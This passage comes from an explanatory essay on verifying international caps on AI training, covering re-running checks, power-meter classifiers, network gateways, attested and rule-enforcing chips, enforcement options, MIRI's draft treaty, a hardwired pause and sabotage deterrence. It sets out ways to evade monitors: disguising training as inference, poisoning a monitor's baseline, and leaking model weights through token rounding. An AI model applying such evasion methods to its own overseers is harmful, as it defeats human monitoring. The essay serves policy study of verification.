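| 10^23 | 0.32% | 931 | 0.032% | 9,317 |

The number of checks inspectors need depends only on the share of the work that is false. A forbidden run of a given size is a smaller share of the work at a larger site, so larger sites need more checks.

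Inspectors also can't wait until the end of the quarter, because the company could finish the 10^25 run in 29 days by using every chip. Eight checks a week might work better. A company that cheated with all its chips would fail the first check. One that used a third of them would have a 95% chance of being caught in the first week, with less than a tenth of the run complete.

These numbers are correct only if a check always recognises false records and never rejects honest ones. Neither is true yet. Chips round their results slightly differently depending on the order in which they add numbers, so repeating an honest computation may not give exactly the same result. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training systems optimised for speed. If 0.1% of honest segments failed their check, 931 checks would have a 61% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

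Inspectors can tolerate small differences, but a cheater could then hide small changes within the tolerance. The design in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* limits this by adding up the differences and certifying the model only if the totals stay low. A company might also skip the computation and invent records that pass the test, and inspectors would need further tests to catch this. If they recognised only half of the false records, they would need about twice as many checks.

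In principle, cryptographic proofs could replace re-running a calculation, because a company could prove it had done the calculation without revealing the inputs. *OVIG* finds that current proof systems still require too much computation for routine use in training large models.

### Idle chips and power meters

If a company reports that its chips were idle, inspectors have no samples of work to re-run. They can check the claim with power meters, because working chips use much more electricity than idle ones. Power readings may also help inspectors tell training from inference.

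In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. From five seconds of data, a classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. Training is recognisable mainly because the chip regularly pauses its heavy calculations to update the model, which briefly lowers its power draw.

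Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three, and it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The disguise that was hardest to detect scattered small updates to a few of the model's parameters among large amounts of inference. The classifier caught it 48 to 88% of the time, and a rule designed to detect the power dips raised this to at least 98%. All four disguises slowed training, by 28 to 69%.

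A classifier may still miss a disguise that nobody has thought of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this problem by comparing each workload with recordings of permitted work and flagging anything that looked different. On one chip, with a small model, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips with separate monitors would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips.

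The company could also corrupt the recordings of permitted work by secretly training a model while the inspectors make them. The monitor would then treat training as normal. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold, one form of hidden training became undetectable. The monitor still raised no alarms on permitted work, so the inspectors would have no warning that it had failed. They could reduce this risk by controlling the chips while they make the recordings.

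Putting one meter on the building's power supply would be simpler. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls together. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work between exchanges, escaped detection for a full day in 13% of runs. In a small experiment, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% more computation.

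Nobody has yet tested this method at a real data centre. A company could smooth out the rhythm of its power use by putting a battery between the chips and the meter, although inspectors could respond by moving the meter closer to the chips.

Power meters are better for detecting training than for measuring how much of it took place. The energy an operation needs depends on the voltage, the number format and even the numbers themselves, and the chips' operator controls all three. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on Nvidia's A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* In the worst case, power readings alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work.

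When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and the operator accepted other restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9%. At the example site, the operator could still hide at least 1.8 × 10^24 operations a quarter. This is well below a cap of 10^25 but nearly twice a cap of 10^24, so checking a low cap would require much more precise evidence.

### A gateway without a shared chip

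Inspectors can also record what enters and leaves the site. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for data centres that serve customers. It sits on every link to the outside world and works as follows:

1. It rewrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
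2. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only these to the inspectors.
3. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light in two without any electronics, gives the company a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The company can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else left.
4. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the company has to send the data behind them to a secure cluster for re-running.

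The rewriting in the first step needs random numbers, and a side that chose them alone could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

The design's main attraction is that neither side has to trust the other's processors. Each uses its own and watches the other's output through the splitters. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a company that misreported 0.1% of its traffic.

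The gateway alone can't show that no forbidden training took place, because training happens inside the site, but it does make the resulting model harder to use. The company would struggle to send the model out, and if it served customers with it from the same site, inspectors who re-ran the customers' queries on the declared model would get different answers. The company could still use the forbidden model inside the site, perhaps for AI research, and smuggle out a few valuable conclusions. Catching this would require power meters or taps between the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that tapping all the traffic between chips would require changes to some of the most advanced and closely guarded hardware at the site.

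The largest leak is through the answers sent to customers. A language model produces text in fragments called tokens, and small rounding differences can change which token it picks. A company could exploit these differences to encode about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Signaling through faked hardware failures would leak only about a kilobit a day. The best remedy is to make inference exactly repeatable. This is already possible under fixed conditions, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that does it for a large commercial model.

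Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway in software but haven't built it. The simulation handled 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries about 2,500 times as much. Similar equipment already works at high speeds in financial and military networks, and the researchers estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

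### Slower connections

An agreement could reduce the need to monitor computations by making large training runs impractical at some sites. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would limit the speed of the connections between chips. Inspectors would examine cables and switches but wouldn't need to see any data.

If a model has 100 billion parameters and groups of chips have to exchange two bytes per parameter after every training step, they exchange 200 gigabytes each time. This takes four seconds at 400 gigabits per second but 27 minutes at one gigabit per second. A chatbot's answer is only a few kilobytes, so customers would hardly notice the slower connection, as long as each group of chips could hold the whole model.

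Developers could get around these speed limits by exchanging results less often, as they can when dividing a run among several sites. If groups of chips exchanged results once every 500 steps and each step took ten seconds, they would compute for 83 minutes and then spend 27 minutes exchanging data, losing only about a quarter of their time. Speed limits are therefore a useful extra obstacle at sites that only serve customers, but they don't prove that no training took place. They also don't suit sites where companies do permitted training, which needs fast connections.

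### Chips that sign their own records

Chips could provide the most precise evidence, because they have direct access to the code and data they process. Attestation, in which a chip signs a record of its work, relies on two security features. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software logs what the chip runs, and the chip signs the log with a secret key that its owner can't read. Confidential computing lets several parties supply encrypted data to a program they have all examined. The hardware decrypts the data only for that program, then signs the result.

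At the example site, a program could combine the logs of all 10,000 chips and report only that no run exceeded 10^25 operations. The approved software would also have to stop the company from deleting logs, since a missing log could hide a forbidden run. Confidential computing could also let inspectors run safety tests on a model without seeing the model or showing the company the tests.

Some of the technology for this already exists. Nvidia sells chips with confidential computing, and Huawei and Google have developed or announced versions. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to evaluate models confidentially. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it usable at a limited scale for information that isn't very sensitive.

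A treaty would need much stronger protection, because the owner of a chip could spend years attacking it with the help of an intelligence service. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that in 2020 researchers including a graduate student used a laptop to break an Intel security module with a high security certification. Four years later, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in the confidential computing and related technology that it and its competitor AMD make. Nobody can repair a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

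The manufacturer might also have built a hidden function into the chip. China would have to trust American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Harack and colleagues write that nobody can feasibly examine the whole structure of an advanced chip, and that any method that might work would destroy the chip.

One proposal is to put as much of the verification as possible in separate devices. These can be simple, and factories can make them with older, better understood technology. Both governments could agree on a published design, oversee production and take apart a random sample. If 1% of the devices contained a secret change, examining 299 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device, provided the examiners could recognise the change.

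Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce such devices in as little as several months, whereas new features in AI chips would take years to spread. A few months seems optimistic to equip a whole country's data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that precise monitoring might need one device per chip, or millions in total.

### Chips that enforce the rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could prevent violations as well as report them. The design, flexHEG, puts each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor. The processors at a site could add up the operations in a training run and stop the run once it reached the cap.

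If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The rules could change as AI developed. For example, the guarantee processor might require a software update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. Depending on the agreement, the chip's owner, a government or a group of states could set the rules.

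Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but several technical problems remain. They expect that early versions may be less secure, and they acknowledge that the technology could govern only the most advanced AI.

The power to block chips is itself dangerous. If every update needed approval from both the United States and China, either could shut down the other's data centres by withholding approval, perhaps just before a war. A criminal or a third state that gained control of the update system could do the same. Petrie and colleagues would require several parties to approve rules and would make it impossible to trigger the destruction of chips remotely. They also propose irrevocably allowing some workloads.

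*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a milder option, in which chips need regularly renewed licences to keep working, but the inspected country issues them. The inspectors can see every licence but can't refuse one. This gives up automatic enforcement, but a government is much more likely to let a rival monitor its chips than to let it switch them off.

### What employees can add

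People install, maintain and inspect all of these systems, and a company that wanted to deceive the inspectors would usually need some of its employees to help. The whistleblower programmes and interviews that could expose a hidden project could therefore also expose deception at a declared site. Employees there could confidentially read some of the company's claims and tell the inspectors if they were false.

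Interviewers could protect secrets by asking only questions from a narrow, agreed list. They might ask a technician whether chips the company reported as idle in March had been switched off. The answer would reveal nothing about how the company designs its models. For now, there are many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models, though far fewer people might know about a violation.

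### From designs to working inspections

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study these options together. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published a joint paper, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. It groups the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Roughly, interviews and inspections would belong to the first group, cryptographic records and re-running to the second, and special chips and network devices to the third. The paper treats the approaches as complementary. It says they vary in maturity and need more research and testing, which the two countries would have to conduct in a way that both trust.

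The designs are still far from a working system. Researchers have tested power probes on single chips and simulated the building-wide meter and the network gateway. Companies sell chips with attestation features, but none that would be secure against a hostile state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends running pilot projects and paying experts to try to defeat the systems. A company could volunteer a site with no military customers for the first pilot, so that a mistake would reveal fewer secrets.

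An agreement with a lower cap needs more of this verification. At a site with 10,000 chips, breaking a 10^25 cap would take up so much of the capacity that fairly crude methods (a few re-runs, power meters and interviews) might catch it. A 10^24 cap would require all of these methods to work much better than they do now.

If inspectors can't establish what some chips are doing, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the owner switch them off and let the inspectors confirm that they stay off. In the worst case, the whole site would shut down. Switching chips off exposes almost no secrets and needs little new technology, but every idle chip costs its owner money, so companies would have a strong reason to help develop a better way to verify what chips are doing.

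## What happens when a party cheats or refuses to join?

Detecting a violation doesn't by itself stop it. In a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", the strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the arms control debate focused too much on finding cheaters and too little on what would happen to them. A government that expects to discourage, avoid or absorb the response has little reason to fear being caught, even by good inspectors.

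In the repeated game described earlier, the chance of punishment deters cheating. It equals the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that anyone responds. If inspectors catch 90% of violations and the other parties act on a quarter of those, a cheater faces a 23% chance of punishment. That is more than the 11% required in the example where T is 5, but far less than the 94% required where T is 20.

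### Why a finding may lead to nothing

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, examined four possible consequences of a detected violation: a reaction from world opinion, a political reaction from the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the treaty, and measures that go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question*, recounts Iklé's doubts about them. Iklé considered world opinion weak because people soon forget. He expected sanctions to influence cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and thought the injured government might drop them to protect another policy it cared about more.

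Merely restoring the earlier situation is also a weak deterrent. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because a successful cheater gets ahead and an unsuccessful one is only back where it would have been without a treaty. He therefore wanted the injured country to arm more heavily than before, which would mean spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race. His argument is too pessimistic about parties that value the treaty, since they lose something when it ends, but it fits a government that never wanted restraint and signed mainly to slow its rival.

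If a country cheats on an AI agreement, it may not be possible to restore the previous balance. If the country trains models in secret for six months before anyone notices, and its rival then needs three months to restart its own programme, the cheater is nine months ahead.

Other countries may not help respond to a violation. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little in Iraq's, because neither group felt threatened. A secret AI training run might concern more countries, since a model that escaped control could harm everyone. But a government that saw the run as part of a contest between Washington and Beijing could still choose not to get involved.

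Countries that don't want to act can also dispute the evidence. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, but failed to convince many US allies. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons, and critics doubted that evidence too. Evidence of a forbidden training run might consist of power readings and failed re-runs, which few foreign ministers could judge.

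Enforcement has not always failed. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci believed that sanctions helped persuade North Korea to make the concessions Washington wanted in 1994, and the resulting freeze on its plutonium production lasted about eight years. But North Korea was poor and had no bomb yet, which made it much easier to pressure than the United States or China would be.

### From questions to air strikes

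The parties to an AI agreement could respond to a violation in several ways, from mild to severe:

| Response | What it does | Credibility against a nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Makes the suspect explain itself | High, but the suspect can stall |
| Suspension | Withholds votes, approvals or shared benefits | High, but the suspect may expel inspectors in return |
| Loss of chips and trade | Slows AI development and hurts the economy | Depends on who controls the supplies and who can bear the cost |
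| Resumed development | Removes the advantage of cheating alone | High, unless the others fear the race more than losing it |
| Sabotage | Delays the project | Moderate, if the attack is small and hard to trace |
| Force | Destroys chips and buildings | Low, except where survival seems to be at stake |

Consultation has to be fast. Under the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a party suspected of cheating would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Five days is still slow for some violations, because a large site could break the draft's cap within days.

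Losing access to chips would hurt most countries badly, because few can make their own. China can make some, and it can also retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers worldwide depend on, and it and the United States soon agreed to a truce in their trade war. Each country can therefore damage the other's economy, but only if its government is willing to damage its own as well.

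Parties could make sanctions more credible by agreeing on them in advance. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a "snapback" clause, under which earlier UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025, and the sanctions legally came back, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI agreement could similarly suspend chip deliveries unless all the other parties voted to continue them.

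A threat to resume development is believable because a frightened government would probably do so anyway. But as Gan's model showed, the threat stops being believable if a race would be worse for the punisher than letting the cheater win.

Governments have used sabotage and force to stop weapons programmes, but mostly against countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never attacked them. China had only a small arsenal then, and a country with a large one would be even harder to threaten.

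### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is a nearly complete treaty text, with monitoring, a decision-making body and a plan for dealing with violators. The United States and China would lead a coalition and initially be the only members of its executive council. The council would oversee a technical body that tracked chips and monitored their use.

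The draft would cap training at 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Companies could still run existing models there.

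More unusually, the coalition would prohibit research that made general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would stay legal. The draft bases this ban on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10^25 operations today would fit under the 10^24 cap in just over two years. A single breakthrough can reduce the necessary computation much faster. The transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, cut it by a factor of about 7.

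To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that permitted runs used only approved methods. MIRI's researchers think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. They may be right about large teams, but two people with a good idea and an ordinary computer would leave very little to find, and the draft acknowledges that small efforts on new kinds of AI would be hard to detect.

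The draft assumes little trust in monitoring, so the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort and receive all the technical body's data. It assumes much more agreement about the danger, because its researchers believe that cheating would bring no real advantage, since whoever built superintelligence would lose control of it. A government that thought it could control the system would see a real advantage in cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

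Responding to violations also depends on cooperation. The council could order extra monitoring, make a country give up hardware or call for sanctions, but only by consensus. As written, this rule would let either China or the United States block a finding against itself or a challenge inspection of its own sites. The obvious fix is to exclude the accused party from the vote, or to use an automatic penalty like the one in the Iran deal.

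If milder measures failed, or there was no time for them, any member with credible evidence could take "protective actions", from cyberattacks on a project to military strikes on data centres. These would have to be proportionate and stop once the threat had ended. The other members would promise not to treat such an action as a provocation or retaliate for it. The United States seems unlikely to keep that promise if a Chinese missile hit a data centre in Texas.

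MIRI's researchers acknowledge that an agreement would require the world to give up useful AI, perhaps for decades, and the United States to give up its lead. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets, AI companies and their investors would lose money, and governments could abuse their powers over researchers. MIRI's researchers reply that building superintelligence would concentrate power far more, and that governments don't accept anything like a 10% chance of extinction in other fields. Whether an agreement is worth these drawbacks depends mostly on how far one believes that estimate of extinction risk, and experts disagree widely about it.

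AI progress since the draft was written may have weakened the design more than any of these objections. The design focuses on training because monitoring how people use finished models would be far more intrusive. But according to the draft, a treaty would also have to control inference once existing AI could automate much of AI research. Claude is still far from doing all of Anthropic's research, but a coalition formed now would have to worry about what existing models were doing on permitted chips.

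The draft also allows chips to exist, which keeps the breakout time short because a country that openly expelled the inspectors would still have its data centres. Destroying the chips and the factories could give everyone else a decade's warning, but MIRI's researchers thought it would cost too much. *AI breakout time* cites the nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent for basing a pause on breakout time. That deal limited centrifuges and enriched uranium so that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb. The deal also shows the weakness of this approach, because Iran stopped observing the limits after the United States left.

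### Countries that stay out or leave

A deal between the United States and China alone would not last. MIRI's researchers estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both paused, some other country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries would therefore have to persuade other countries to join or keep them from catching up.

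Only members of the agreement would get access to AI chips, under supervision. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly restricts sales of certain chemicals to countries that haven't joined. Roberts notes that some of these chemicals matter to ordinary industry, so staying out puts a country at a disadvantage. Losing access to chips would be a greater disadvantage, and smaller countries could hardly build their own supply chain. Taiwan would need special treatment because it makes most of the world's advanced chips but most governments don't recognise it as a state. It already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and MIRI's researchers suggest something similar for chips.

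These measures would probably work against a country that had few chips and needed foreign trade, but they would be less effective against one with nuclear weapons and a large smuggling network. North Korea, for example, has kept its nuclear weapons through two decades of UN sanctions.

Leaving would be harder than under most treaties. The draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing country would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or permanently disable them. If the country later tried to build superintelligence, the coalition could attack it. A small country might comply, but a superpower that was leaving in order to race would have no reason to surrender the chips it needed.

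The draft mentions stronger methods, such as giving each power a remote switch to disable the other's chips, or placing important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Like an exchange of hostages, both would make leaving the agreement very damaging. But as with chips that need a rival's approval to keep running, they would also let one side cripple the other in a crisis unrelated to AI.

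### Making chips that can't train

The "hardwired pause" would reduce the need to police behaviour by having factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Existing training chips would gradually go out of service, and the pause could last ten years. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed it in a working paper in October 2026. Nautilus interviewed two of them, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

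Running a trained model, which is called inference, doesn't change its weights, so a chip built for inference can leave out operations that training needs. The most restrictive version builds an approved model's design and weights into the circuits, so nobody can change them. Such chips already exist, but they sell poorly because a new model soon makes the old one obsolete. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that a pause would make these chips more attractive by removing that problem.

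Governments could enforce the switch through a few suppliers. ASML's most advanced lithography machines depend on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss, and neither the machines nor the mirrors are easy to copy or smuggle. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

Fithian says the plan's designers consider only a case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can check the other. Both governments are then the conditional cooperators described at the start. The plan has little to offer if either would rather win than pause. Fithian thinks outsiders could slow a determined superpower by cutting off its supplies, but that forcing it to pause would be much harder than getting it to agree.

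Until the old chips are gone, the plan needs the same searches and workload checks as any other cap. Fithian expects a census to find the vast majority of them because businesses declare expensive equipment to reduce their taxes. That is plausible for honest companies, but a government running a secret project could leave the chips off its tax records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and that replacing what people already use takes longer. The plan would be most vulnerable at the beginning, before monitoring had matured.

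Size makes cheating harder. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with more than 100,000 chips over four to six months, according to Fithian, and a cheater would have to do much more to get ahead. If Astra took 100,000 chips for five months, a run ten times as large would need about 420,000 chips for a year. This estimate becomes much less reassuring if training keeps getting more efficient:

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Chips needed now | After two years | After five years |
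|---|---|---|---|
| None | 420,000 | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| 1.5-fold | 420,000 | 185,000 | 55,000 |
| Threefold | 420,000 | 46,000 | 1,700 |
| Sixfold | 420,000 | 12,000 | 54 |

Progress might well slow during a pause, because researchers discover many improvements by training models. But small experiments could continue on hidden or ordinary computers, and existing models could suggest what to try. The proposal's supporters acknowledge that how long it would last depends on efficiency gains. Unless those gains stay far below recent rates, ten years looks too optimistic, which is why MIRI's draft also restricts research.

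Existing models could also improve without new training. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that a model trained below the usual limits can reach frontier performance if its operator uses more computation on each answer, for example by letting it reason longer or sampling many attempts. Inference-only chips would make this cheaper. A pause on training would still stop the biggest jumps in capability, but it would not hold capability constant. A party could also get around a pause by training on the old chips at scattered sites. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though frontier models are much larger.

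In a version of the op-ed published by Mint, the three researchers also warn that Washington and Beijing might lack the patience to cooperate for years, and that the companies that own the approved models could become privileged monopolies. To let some research continue, they suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where developers could use training chips openly. A fixed end date would weaken the deterrent against late cheating, because a country that cheats in the ninth year has little future cooperation left to lose.

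### Keeping ahead instead

Some people would rather rely on an American lead in AI than on a promise from China. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, Amodei's plan to slow AI includes strict limits on chip exports. In September he listed coordination with authoritarian governments as the last of his three steps, which he would attempt "to the extent this is possible". He says caution is needed partly because compliance is hard to verify.

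Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets out the strategy in more detail, arguing that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies. The government would stop chip smuggling and remote access to chips abroad, restrict chipmaking equipment, and prevent "distillation", in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic fears that China's government would use the best AI for repression and war. It also argues that a close race would push both countries to neglect safety, and that talks with China on safety would go best from a position of strength.

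A lead also gives the leader time for safety work. If the United States is 12 months ahead and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed, China catches up after 24 months. In those two years American companies would make one year's progress, so they would gain 12 months for safety work. The gain would be the same however quickly they used up the lead.

The export controls have clearly limited China's supply of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's output falls to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027, measured in computing power, and a study in which tighter rules would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. IFP calculates that if the United States sold China its H200 chips, Chinese laboratories could build supercomputers close to the best American ones, though training would cost about 50% more. The effect on models is less clear, since Chinese developers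 have nearly caught up on benchmarks. Anthropic would say this shows that the loopholes need closing. It could also mean a lead in chips doesn't reliably produce a lead in capability.

Even a country with a large lead might not use it for safety. The leading American companies are in a close race with each other regardless of what China does, so the United States would need domestic rules or an agreement among companies to use its lead that way. A government with a lead may also prefer to keep it, as President Trump's reluctance to add guardrails suggests.

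The lead also makes an agreement harder to reach. A country that is behind has reason to refuse inspections, because a freeze would preserve its disadvantage and inspectors would reveal how far behind it is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that if AI speeds up AI research, the country that is behind may never catch up. That country would then want assurance that the leader wouldn't use AI to undermine the weaker side's nuclear deterrent. An American promise to be responsible is unlikely to provide that assurance, just as a Chinese promise wouldn't satisfy the United States.

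Export controls also use up a possible punishment, because the United States can't deter a breach by threatening to cut off China's chips if it has already done so. It could still offer to restore supplies in exchange for inspections. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that a longer lead would strengthen America's negotiating position, and they propose developing verification technology at the same time. This is a better version of the strategy, but it works only if the United States is willing to trade away part of its lead, whereas Anthropic's paper argues for locking that lead in.

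Controls may eventually weaken the supply chain that both treaty designs rely on, because they give China a reason to build its own. Anthropic sees little evidence that China will succeed soon. *The Closing Window* warns that tracking new chips would become much harder if more countries could make them, and that this would be difficult to reverse.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* argues that fear of rapid AI progress drove the original 2022 controls, and that loosening them may be sensible if superintelligence is far away. The recent acceleration at Anthropic weakens this argument, though it doesn't establish that superintelligence is close.

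### Threatening to sabotage

The other substitute for an agreement requires neither a lead in AI nor rivals' consent. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang (2025) called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is an analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, states would not make aggressive attempts to dominate through AI because they would expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded, by means ranging from cyberattacks to missiles.

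Hendrycks and Khoja's argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) is partly a prediction that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, because no superpower would passively allow a rival to turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that stabilising measures could turn this dangerous impulse into deterrence.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* traces a similar idea to a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. He wanted an international ban on frontier AI development, with members willing to enforce it by air strikes on rogue data centres. Both ideas assume that outsiders can recognise dangerous progress and stop it by destroying the project.

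The main problem with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that deterrence depends on seeing a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM's inventors underestimate how hard this is. Unlike a missile launch, an algorithmic breakthrough may leave no trace outside the company that made it.

Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is running a dangerous project, and that a country attacks whenever its spies report one. The spies notice a real project 60% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none. After an alarm, the chance that the project is real is only 24%, so about three attacks in four would hit harmless work. A rival with no such project would still face a 10% chance of attack each year, which gives it less reason to comply. If inspectors raised the detection rate to 90% and cut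 false alarms to 1%, an alarm would be right 83% of the time. Sabotage therefore needs much the same knowledge that verification would supply. But a country that fears sabotage has more reason to hide its data centres, because an attacker can use the evidence of its compliance to find targets.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage could hold back a rival's progress for long. A successful attack on a data centre destroys chips and delays a training run, but the engineers keep their knowledge and may have copies of the partly trained model elsewhere. If the attack comes after training, it may achieve nothing. States would also find it hard to agree on what level of capability should trigger an attack, since nobody knows which level is decisive. Because the stakes are high and information is poor, each side's calculations could change quickly.

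*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that some rivals may be impossible to sabotage effectively. A state that couldn't stop a dangerous project this way might see few alternatives to war. The deterrent would probably also be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would let smaller projects reach the same capability. But the paper acknowledges that an unrestrained race also risks escalation, and that deterrence would give researchers more time to solve safety problems if it did slow development.

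The two nuclear powers could make threats against each other's AI projects less dangerous by saying which projects they would attack and letting the other side show that it had none. This would require definitions, declarations and some kind of inspection, which are most of the parts of a treaty. MIRI's draft treaty also combines inspections with the threat of sabotage, but it starts with inspections and keeps sabotage as a last resort.
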